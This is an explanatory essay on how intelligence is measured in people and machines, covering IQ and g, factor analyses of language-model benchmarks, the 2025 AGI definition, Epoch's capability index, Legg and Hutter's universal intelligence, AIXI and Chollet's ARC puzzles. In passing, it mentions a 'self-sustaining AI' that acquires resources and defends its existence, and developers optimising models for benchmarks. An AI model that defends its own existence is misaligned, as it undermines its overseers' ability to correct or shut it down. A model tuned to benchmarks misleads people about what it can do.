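An IQ score summarises a person's results on a battery of tests by comparing them with those of other people of the same age. The usual scale is IQ = 100 + 15z, where z is how many standard deviations the person is above or below the average. Someone with an IQ of 115 did better than about 84% of the comparison group, and someone with an IQ of 130 did better than about 98%. The scale has no zero point that means "no intelligence", so a person with an IQ of 120 isn't 20% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100.

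### School and work

Binet built his first scale to find Parisian schoolchildren who needed extra help, so later tests in that tradition should predict success at school, and they do. Roth, Becker and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and School Grades*, combined 240 samples totalling more than 105,000 pupils and estimated a correlation of 0.54 between test scores and grades. But grades also depend largely on written tests, so they aren't fully independent evidence for intelligence tests.

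Job performance is a more independent check on test scores, but the evidence from it has weakened. For years the standard estimate of the correlation between the two was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered it to 0.31.

They disputed a statistical correction. Employers can only rate the work of people they have hired. If an employer hires only the top scorers on a test, their scores span a narrow range, which makes the correlation with performance look smaller than it would be among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. But many of the original studies tested existing employees whom the employer had chosen in other ways. Their scores already varied about as much as those of applicants, so the adjustment was too large.

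A correlation of 0.31 means that test scores share about 10% of their variance with job performance, compared with 26% at the old figure. Structured interviews predict performance better than tests do in the new estimates, with a correlation of 0.42. Given these estimates, g seems to be a moderate predictor of job performance, though Krakauer still calls it a strong one, citing a 1997 source.

### What g might be

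Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Others have proposed that it is processing speed, the efficiency of neurons or a particular brain network. On all these views, g is a real property of a person that causes good scores on many tests. Krakauer calls this psychological g and distinguishes it from psychometric g, the statistical pattern in test scores. Hardly anyone disputes that this pattern exists.

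The pattern can arise without a common cause. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small, independent mental processes. Suppose there are 1,000 processes and each test uses a random 500. Any two tests then share about 250, half of what each uses, and their scores correlate at 0.5. This gives the same table of correlations as the four tests above, although no single process accounts for the correlations. Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway published a more specific version, process overlap theory, in 2016. They proposed that many different tests need the same few processes for controlling attention and holding information in mind, along with others that only one kind of test needs.

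Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, explains the correlations by abilities helping each other develop. A larger vocabulary helps a child follow an argument, and better reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean. In a simple version, a child's eventual vocabulary equals a talent for words plus a quarter of their eventual reasoning score, and reasoning equals a separate talent plus a quarter of vocabulary. If the two talents vary equally and are unrelated, vocabulary and reasoning still correlate at 0.47.

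Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, relay the objection that factor analysis can show that a common cause is possible but can't rule out the alternatives. To decide between these explanations, researchers need other evidence, such as whether improving one ability also improves others. Under mutualism, training a child's vocabulary should eventually raise reasoning a little. If a common cause is responsible, the training should raise only vocabulary, unless it also changes the cause.

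One can also use g as shorthand for doing well on many tests, without making any claim about causes. Used this way, g resembles a share index, which rises when most shares rise but doesn't push them up. This is enough for predicting grades, but it is less satisfying as an account of intelligence because it doesn't explain why anyone is able to solve a problem.

### A population of one

An IQ score belongs mainly to the person, according to the opening section's swap test. Everyone gets the same questions under much the same conditions, so two people who exchange seats keep their own scores. The engineer could take the test in prison. The situation still has some effect, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite evidence that teachers' expectations and people's awareness of stereotypes about their group affect some groups' scores more than others'.

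But g describes differences within a population. If everyone had equally good memories, memory tests would not correlate with anything and would drop out of the general factor, although people would still need memory to think. If everyone had identical minds, the factor would disappear, although nobody would be less intelligent. So we can't measure g in an isolated agent. The robot on the open floor has an empowerment of 3.70 bits even if it is the only robot ever built, whereas a g score for it would require other robots, several tests and correlations between the results.

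An IQ score for an AI system has a similar problem. It would show where the system's answers rank among people's, but that rank gets its meaning from correlations among people's test scores. Researchers who want a general factor for machines have to look for it in the scores of many machines.

### Language models as test-takers

Ilić and Gignac treated language models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. They began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Many were near copies of one another, and including them all would be like testing the same person many times, so the researchers removed models with very similar scores or names until 591 remained. They found much the same results in two larger samples.

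Kearns reports that models' scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73 and that the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, making it stronger than the general factor in people. Models with more parameters had higher factor scores, though the gains diminished with size. Below the general factor, tests of specialised knowledge and tests of reading and writing formed a single group, whereas the CHC model puts them in separate broad abilities.

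*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. It concluded that many of today's benchmarks measure the same thing, which limits how much they can show. The number of factors isn't quite settled, though. Kearns also describes a study of 29 models that found three correlated factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

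It is harder to say whether any of these factors is intelligence. Ilić and Gignac named theirs "artificial general ability" because models may mostly show achievement, meaning knowledge and skill they have already acquired. One of their tests of fluid reasoning was HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene. In one item, a dog is running around to avoid a bath, and the right answer is that the woman gets it wet and it runs away again. Fluid reasoning is supposed to apply to unfamiliar problems, but continuing a passage of text is about the most familiar problem a language model could have. A test can therefore lose construct validity when it is given to machines instead of people.

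Contamination adds to the doubt, because a model may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training. This could inflate individual scores and also create a general factor. If some companies prepare their models for all the popular benchmarks and others prepare for none, the first group's models will do better on all of them, and the resulting general factor will reflect test preparation.

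### Newer models are better at everything

Krakauer examines whether the general factor instead reflects the passage of time. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both grow with age. Language models likewise improve on almost everything from year to year, so a sample of models from several years will show positive correlations between abilities even if those abilities are otherwise unrelated.

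His data cover 39 models released from 2019 to 2025, of which 19 had scores on all five of his core benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance. When he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model fell above or below the line, the share dropped to 77%. So progress over time explains part of the general factor, but models that score above the trend on one benchmark still tend to score above it on the others.

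Krakauer compares the 90% with the 40 to 60% usually reported for people, but he used only five tests, and the share tends to be higher with fewer tests. The formula above gives 56 to 60% for five human tests with typical correlations. That is still well below 77%, so the difference between models and people is probably real. It may arise because most models have similar architectures and have learned from overlapping text.

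He also argues that the factor has weakened as companies have begun building models that reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 on. The later group contains only four models, so this is very weak evidence.

Arithmetic explains another result that he takes as a sign of specialisation masked by the general factor. After he removed that factor from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Once you subtract what a set of scores has in common, the remainders have to roughly cancel out, so they tend to correlate negatively. For five equally correlated tests, the remainders correlate at exactly −0.25 even if there is no specialisation. The positive correlations that remained are better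 evidence of specialisation. Two hard benchmarks of mathematics and science still correlated at 0.59, and a benchmark of school arithmetic correlated at 0.53 with one of programming.

### Ten abilities and one total

Some researchers grade each AI system on a list of human abilities rather than studying a population. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from the CHC model, left out physical ones such as touch and movement, and made each ability worth 10 points out of a total of 100. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

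| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could learn something, such as a person's name, and recall it the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide this by giving the model a lot of text each time, which is expensive and doesn't work for tasks that take weeks.

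The ten abilities come from factor analysis of human scores, but the total does not measure g. Researchers fix the weights in advance, and the total doesn't depend on how any other system performs. They can therefore score a single machine, which they could not do with g, but they have to justify the weights.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and accept that other weights would be reasonable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn 9 points for speed while being unable to retain anything, and doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) questions using a simple average. GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 32 if memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally. It would fall to 0 if the score were the geometric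 mean, which multiplies the ten results together and takes the tenth root.

No choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, though, because GPT-5 scored at least as high on all ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile, because a system with a total of 90 could still have a kind of amnesia.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability score and describes the result as "similar to an IQ test". Epoch has to compare models that never took the same tests, because developers stop using old benchmarks once they become too easy.

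The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))). On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, the expected score is 12% for a model with a capability of 140, 50% for one at 150 and 88% for one at 160. The program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so models tested on both old and new benchmarks connect the two. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

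Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. In November 2026 Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, gave the record as 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023. Claude Fable 5.2 is therefore further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but calling it 43% more capable than GPT-4 would be meaningless.

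According to Epoch AI, the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Comparing such rates assumes that 10 points represent the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, which Epoch says is true in theory. Globaia reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found scores on Anthropic's version of the index rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. If points are easier to gain near the top, some of this acceleration could come from the scale rather than from faster progress.

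The index also has the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Epoch notes that developers can optimise for particular tests, which would make some models look more capable than they are. It also notes that a highly specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its own field. Epoch partly addresses this by publishing separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so a model might have 160 in mathematics and 155 overall.

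### Against a single line

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single score can measure general intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to list and weight them. For any model of intelligence that produces a score, an equally plausible model will produce a very different one.

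Giving more weight to the tasks people care about would avoid this, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it would be unfair. Humans fail at almost everything in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and can't detect electric fields in water. Judging a language model by how it copes in a desert without power would be like a dolphin judging us by how well we communicate through echolocation.

They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and poor at others in combinations that people rarely show. Mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle doesn't show that a program lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that people lack it. A high IQ score doesn't show that a language model is broadly capable, either. In people, solving the puzzles in IQ tests may go along with other abilities, but that is a correlation within one species.

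A strong general factor in language models is compatible with a very strange profile of abilities. The factor may seem to answer the concern that a single scale loses a lot of information when abilities are only weakly correlated, because models' benchmark scores are strongly correlated. One number can then capture most of the differences among models, but it doesn't reflect an ability that all of them lack. If every model scores 0 for memory storage, that score has no effect on the factor, even though every healthy adult can store memories.

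The argument against a single scale is strongest for comparisons between people and machines. GPT-5 is better than most people at mathematics and worse at remembering what happened the day before, so which one scores higher overall depends on how the abilities are weighted. The argument is weaker for comparisons within one kind, because people's ranks change little from one test battery to another, and GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on every ability in the table. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept both points, because neither requires that all minds fit on one scale.

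### Planning a holiday

Standard tests contain very little about the distant future. None of the 16 broad CHC abilities is planning or foresight. In the 2025 definition of AGI, planning is worth 1 point out of 100. The sample planning question is to plan a 14-day trip to London, Bucharest and Reykjavik, with a fixed number of days in each city, direct flights on only two of the routes and a friend to meet in Bucharest between days 10 and 14.

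Solving this puzzle takes some foresight, but the question includes all the relevant facts and nothing changes during the trip. A real traveller might pay extra for a refundable ticket in case the friend cancels, but that would earn no credit on the test because the friend in the puzzle never cancels.

Most tests give people no opportunity to keep options open. A wrong answer to question 3 uses up time but doesn't remove question 10, whereas an early bad move in chess can lose the game. Researchers had to give people other tasks to find any connection between g and patience or good forecasting, such as the weak correlation with delay discounting in the previous section.

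*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the 2025 definition leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't say whether performing well when prompted is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining AI" for an AI that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. They list it separately from AGI and say that either could arrive first. An AI could therefore score 100 without ever having had to protect its own options, and one that was very good at protecting them might score much lower.

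## Universal intelligence, or reaching goals in many environments

In 2007, Legg and Hutter proposed a principled way to weight all possible goals and environments. Their measure, universal intelligence, covers every environment that a computer program can describe and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is a principled way to weight all possible goals and environments.

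### From a sentence to a formula

Legg and Hutter began with an informal definition based on the ones they had collected: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." To turn it into mathematics, they had to decide what a goal is, which environments to include and how much weight to give each one.

Legg and Hutter express goals through rewards. For example, an environment that gives a reward for checkmate sets the goal of winning at chess. The agent's success in an environment μ is V, the total reward it can expect there. The total reward in any environment cannot exceed 1, so V lies between 0 and 1, and they don't need to choose a discount factor.

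An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far. Legg and Hutter include every environment for which a program can compute these probabilities. Such an environment can still contain chance. For example, a very short program can output the probability that a fair coin lands heads, even though no program can predict the toss. Legg and Hutter add that no known law of physics would put our universe outside this class.

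There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence is the best one. Intelligence tests rely on this principle too. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58.

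Legg and Hutter measure the simplicity of an environment μ by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. The weight of an environment is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves it. This weight is the chance of producing the environment's shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit.

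The universal intelligence of an agent with policy π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π),

where the sum runs over all the environments. The weights add up to at most 1, and so the score also lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose there were only two environments, whose shortest programs had 10 and 20 bits. Their weights would be 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576. An agent that earned 0.5 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one would score about 0.00049. An agent that earned 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one would score about 0.00000095. The first score is 512 times as high, even though the second agent performed perfectly in the complex environment.

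A specialist such as Deep Blue gets a low score because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score below a very basic learner that just records which action has brought the most reward after each observation. A learner that also remembers its previous action would do better still, because it could succeed in an environment that gives a reward only when the agent alternates between two actions.

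Foresight also raises the score. In another of their environments, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. Resting for the first two steps earns about 0.05, while climbing and sliding earns 0.25. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom. Accurate predictions raise the score only if they lead to reward.

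Universal intelligence belongs to the agent by the opening section's swap test. Every agent faces the same environments and can take the same actions in them, so the heir's fortune and the engineer's prison don't affect the score. Unlike g, the score also doesn't require a population. It may not agree well with ordinary judgements about people, though. Legg and Hutter don't know how a human would score. Much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might outperform humans across all computable environments.

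### AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter had defined in 2000, is the agent with the highest possible score. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes it as combining general reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. AIXI starts by treating each environment's weight as the probability that it is in that environment. It revises these probabilities after every observation, then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

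In a small example, the agent considers only two possible environments, with programs of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the agent starts out 80% confident it is in the simpler one. The left button gives a reward of 0.5 only in the simple environment, and the right button gives a reward of 1 only in the complex one. Pressing left has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and pressing right has 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the agent presses left. It then sees that a light is on. The light is always on in the complex environment but only one time in eight in the simple one, so the probability of the complex environment rises to 2/3. The expected reward is now 0.17 for left and 0.67 for right, so the agent switches to the right button.

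AIXI does this for all computable environments at once, considering every sequence of actions and observations that might follow. It keeps its options open only when doing so increases its expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls even the existing approximations impractical. The paper also says these approximations suggest that universal intelligence can improve gradually with more computing power and data, given the right algorithms.

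### A score that no program can compute

To prove that a 20-bit program is the shortest for some environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which will eventually stop, so you can't always be sure that a short program you have found is the shortest. Therefore no program can compute K for every environment, and none can compute the score either.

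Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. They compare it with randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any regularity. No set of tests can establish that a sequence is random, but it would be worse to define randomness as passing some fixed set of tests, because a sequence with a regular pattern could pass them all. This is a good defence of the definition, but its fruitfulness, in Carnap's sense, depends on how well researchers can approximate it.

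The C-Test, an earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo, asks people or programs to continue sequences such as a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the answer is g). It rates each puzzle by a version of complexity that is computable because it takes running time into account. Computing this complexity is still very slow. According to Legg and Veness, finding it for a 15-symbol program meant running more than 2 trillion programs. The C-Test also involves only prediction, so test-takers never have to explore or act on anything.

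Legg and Veness sampled programs at random. Short programs turn up more often in such a sample, so simple environments automatically counted for more, and they didn't need to compute complexity. They used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction that produces random symbols. Each program received the agent's actions and returned observations and rewards between −100 and 100. They ran every program twice, with the rewards reversed the second time, so that an agent acting at random would score 0 on average.

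They tested six kinds of agent:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns how much each action is worth after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also gives earlier actions credit for later rewards |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
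| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents' scores rose in the order of the table, from Random to MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness had expected. In shorter trials MC-AIXI no longer scored highest, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn, but the others stayed in the same order. The results were similar when they changed the number of symbols or swapped the positions of the observation and the reward.

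The result is encouraging, but almost any reasonable test might have ranked the agents this way, since all except Random were learning algorithms, most of them refinements of simpler ones on the list. Human scores would be more informative. In a related test by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, which used small environments with random transitions, people did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that such environments suit algorithms better than people. Their own environments might too, since many of the programs with about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them.

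### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Environments that involve lists have short programs in Lisp, a language built around lists, while those with logical rules have shorter programs in Prolog. Legg and Hutter therefore have to specify a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs all the programs.

The choice of machine has only a limited effect on Kolmogorov complexity. A program for one machine will run on another if you put a translator in front of it, which adds a fixed number of bits. For a string a billion bits long, a few thousand extra bits hardly matter. But each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight in universal intelligence, so even a short translator can have a large effect on an agent's score. Suppose that, on another machine, the 10-bit environment from the earlier example takes 15 bits and the 20-bit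 one takes 5. The second agent would then score 2,048 times as high as the first.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change the ranking, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that the effect can be large. They describe weights that give 99.9% of the total to a single environment. In that environment, one first action brings a reward of 1 forever, and the other brings 0 forever. Every agent that happens to choose the right first action scores above 0.999, whatever it does afterwards, and every other agent scores below 0.001.

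A bad machine can also make AIXI perform badly, because AIXI gets its initial beliefs from the weights. Suppose the weights assign a high probability to an environment that behaves normally while AIXI follows some rule, but gives no reward ever again once AIXI breaks it. AIXI will then follow the rule as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, and will never find out that breaking it would have been harmless. In one example, AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits, and the rule gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

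Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum on another. They also prove that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum on some machine. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". No agent can earn more than AIXI in one environment without earning less in some other, but their results undermine this as an argument for AIXI, because the same is true of every policy. For any policy, there are environments that reward it and punish other policies.

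Nobody would choose these machines for a real test, but excluding them on principle requires a criterion for which machines are natural, and researchers haven't found a satisfactory one. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines can simulate each other, but the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another option is to require short translators between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. This requirement might not exclude much either, because Leike and Hutter calculated that the translators can be quite short for a machine that makes AIXI follow a simple rule such as "do nothing".

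Legg and Veness are more optimistic, because BF was the first machine they tried and it gave sensible results. They suggest that anyone who wants a more complex machine should choose one that resembles the real world, so that common problems get more weight. That would make the measure less universal but probably more useful. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that you wouldn't want to ride in a self-driving car run by AIXI. Google's system would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with cars, but it starts out knowing a lot about driving.

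*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes testing decisions in many environments but objects to using Occam's razor at all. The objection seems partly right, because preferring simple hypotheses can be good reasoning without making success in simple environments more important. But the weights have to be uneven in some way. By the "no free lunch" theorem, roughly, all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, so a measure that weighted all environments equally could not tell agents apart. Choosing a reference machine is therefore much like choosing weights for the ten abilities in the 2025 definition of AGI, except that its effect on the scores is harder to see.

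### Rewards from outside

In the real world, reward signals arise inside a person rather than coming from the environment, as when someone touches something hot and feels pain. Legg and Hutter accept this and say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent. They include this system in the environment for simplicity. They reject giving the agent full control of its rewards because a perfect agent would then award itself the maximum, like a person taking drugs.

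*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how to define AIXI without external rewards. The agent's utility function assigns a value to each possible history of actions and observations, and the environment supplies only the observations. A best policy exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future can't change the value abruptly.

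This allows AIXI to have many more goals, but it doesn't give a way to compare agents. If researchers scored each agent by its own utility function, an agent that valued all histories equally highly would get the highest score even if it did nothing. To compare agents fairly, researchers have to give them all the same goals, as external rewards do.

Leike and Hutter describe an extreme case of an agent that doesn't share those goals, a twin of AIXI that always tries to minimise its reward. The twin needs the same ability to predict and plan as AIXI, yet it gets the lowest possible score. Scoring far below random behaviour is strong evidence of ability, but the formula ranks such an agent as less intelligent than one that acts at random.

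### The cost of thinking

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment does not change until the agent acts, so a chess player who thought for a century before each move would not score lower for the delay. The agent could even be a gigantic table of stored answers. Legg and Hutter say they "simply do not care" how an agent works inside, as long as it succeeds.

Legg and Hutter consider limits on resources either superfluous or wrong as part of a definition of intelligence. If resources are always limited, they argue, every real agent already faces the limits, so the definition doesn't need to mention them. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. The argument about new machines seems right. The argument that limits are superfluous is less convincing, because the formula doesn't penalise an agent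 for taking too long. In Legg and Veness's test, MC-AIXI scored higher the more futures it simulated before each action, so one agent might outscore another only because it spent longer thinking.

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, make the same complaint about AIXI, which would compute forever and never act. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had earlier proposed bounded optimality, which means finding the best program for a particular computer. If the program doesn't choose an action within its time limit, say 0.01 seconds per step, the computer uses a default one. But the computer is still outside the environment, where nothing can damage it.

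Orseau and Ring remove this separation by having the environment compute the agent. Their formula for the agent's value is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

Here πₜ is the agent's code and memory at step t, and ρ gives the probability that the environment will produce that code and memory, given the agent's history so far. The function u gives the value of the history up to that point, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The best agent is the starting program with the highest V among all programs up to some maximum length. The environment determines how much computing the agent can do, so there is no separate time limit. The environment can also rewrite or destroy the agent.

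They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid in which simple rules turn cells on and off. The agent is a square of cells with a "heart", a pattern it must preserve. Small moving patterns called gliders can come from outside and destroy the heart. A good starting program might have to detect and avoid gliders, and every step of its reasoning would take time while they approached.

The example also shows that the measure can reward toughness as much as intelligence. Like the dormant spore in the section on foresight, a heart that never changes does as well as the cleverest agent if no gliders come. The score also depends on ρ, which represents the world the agent will live in, and Orseau and Ring admit we know far too little about it. Their formula describes an agent more realistically, but they have not turned it into a test.

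Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". According to Thórisson, the resources include information and the time available for sensing, planning and reasoning. Someone walking through a city for an hour meets too many combinations of circumstances to have prepared for each one. On this view, intelligence is the ability to work out what to do in circumstances one hasn't prepared for. Ordinary software lacks this ability because it only follows instructions that people have already written.

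Wang's definition almost reverses Legg and Hutter's ranking. Universal intelligence puts AIXI at the top and could rank the gigantic table almost as high. Wang's definition would seem to exclude both because neither has to cope with scarce resources, since AIXI has unlimited computing time and the table already contains every answer.

The word "adaptation" causes some difficulty because it also describes evolution. Thórisson would therefore require that the agent or someone else be able to impose arbitrary constraints on the adaptation, such as washing the dishes before noon or without breaking any. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, which would be closer to what people mean when they call animals and human experts intelligent. Success would also help with measurement, since the definition alone provides no way to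 tell which of two systems adapts better.

Researchers could address part of Wang's concern without changing Legg and Hutter's formula by giving every agent the same computer and the same time for each step. An agent could then not raise its score just by computing for longer. The remaining disagreement would mostly concern AIXI and the gigantic table, which nobody can build.

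## Skill-acquisition efficiency and the ARC tests

Agents given the same computer and the same time can still differ in what they knew or had practised before the test. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, built a definition of intelligence around that difference. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task by supplying enough prior knowledge or training data, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence (Chollet, 2019).

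A developer can use prior knowledge to give a chatbot skill by writing a fixed answer for every question it might get. Nobody would call the chatbot intelligent, because the developer did all the thinking. To show how data can also produce skill, Chollet imagines a program that stores recorded situations from a video game with the right action for each. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar one and copies the action. With enough recordings, it could play any video game well, although it hardly generalises.

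Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, a program that practised the video game Dota 2 for 45,000 years of playing time and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

A person's skill is usually good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn other things. The same inference fails for a chess program such as Deep Blue.

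### The formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

The full formula averages over a stated scope of tasks, weighting each task by how much we value skill at it, and over the courses of training the system might go through. Like universal intelligence, it depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly.

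Priors are the share of the task's shortest solution that the system already contains at the start. Irrelevant knowledge barely counts, so a chess program that also stored recipes would score about the same. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, as a share of the same solution. Noise and repetition of what the system has already learned don't count, but information it failed to absorb counts again when the system sees it again.

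Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution someone would still have to write, given the system's starting knowledge and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. In one of Chollet's examples, a program has to label points on a line. In training, −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true, so the shortest program labels everything above 0 as true. It gets the test point, −0.1, wrong, because that point is also true. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right.

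Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future has a drawback, because a system has to keep information it has no use for yet. He thinks this is why children play games and learn facts that don't help them now. A ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way to get as much candy as possible would be badly prepared for anything else. Keeping such information is a way of keeping options open, but the agent preserves knowledge rather than a favourable position, and this counts toward intelligence in the formula only if it leads to skill later.

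Suppose two programs learn a new card game and both end up winning 70% of the time. The shortest program that plays this well has 1,000 bits. Both learners start with 200 of those bits, so their priors are 0.2, and the generalization difficulty is 0.5 for both. The first learns the other 800 bits the first time it sees them, so its experience is 0.8. The second has to see them three times, so its experience is 2.4. Skill and value are the same for both. Leaving those out, the first scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5 and the second scores 0.5/(0.2 + 2.4) = 0.19. A third program with the whole solution built in would have a generalization difficulty of 0, so it would score 0 even if it also won 70% of its games.

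Chollet chose this scope deliberately. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale, and wants to compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people. He points out that human intelligence is itself specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a few towns, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than if they always went to the farthest remaining town. He also says human minds are poorly adapted to planning more than a few years ahead.

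Like Woodrow in the opening section, Chollet leaves out knowledge a person already has, so his formula would give little credit to an experienced doctor who recognises a rare disease at once. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. Chollet might not object, since he doesn't present his definition as the only valid one.

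### Coloured grids

Chollet published the definition with a test of 1,000 puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. Test-takers have to work out the rule and draw the second grid for a new example. They get three attempts, and every cell must be right.

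In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains a red object and a blue object with a gap between them. In the second grid, the red object has moved until it touches the blue one. The test-taker then sees a new grid and has to draw the red object in its final place. The rule "move the red object three cells to the right" might fit one pair but would fail on another with a wider gap.

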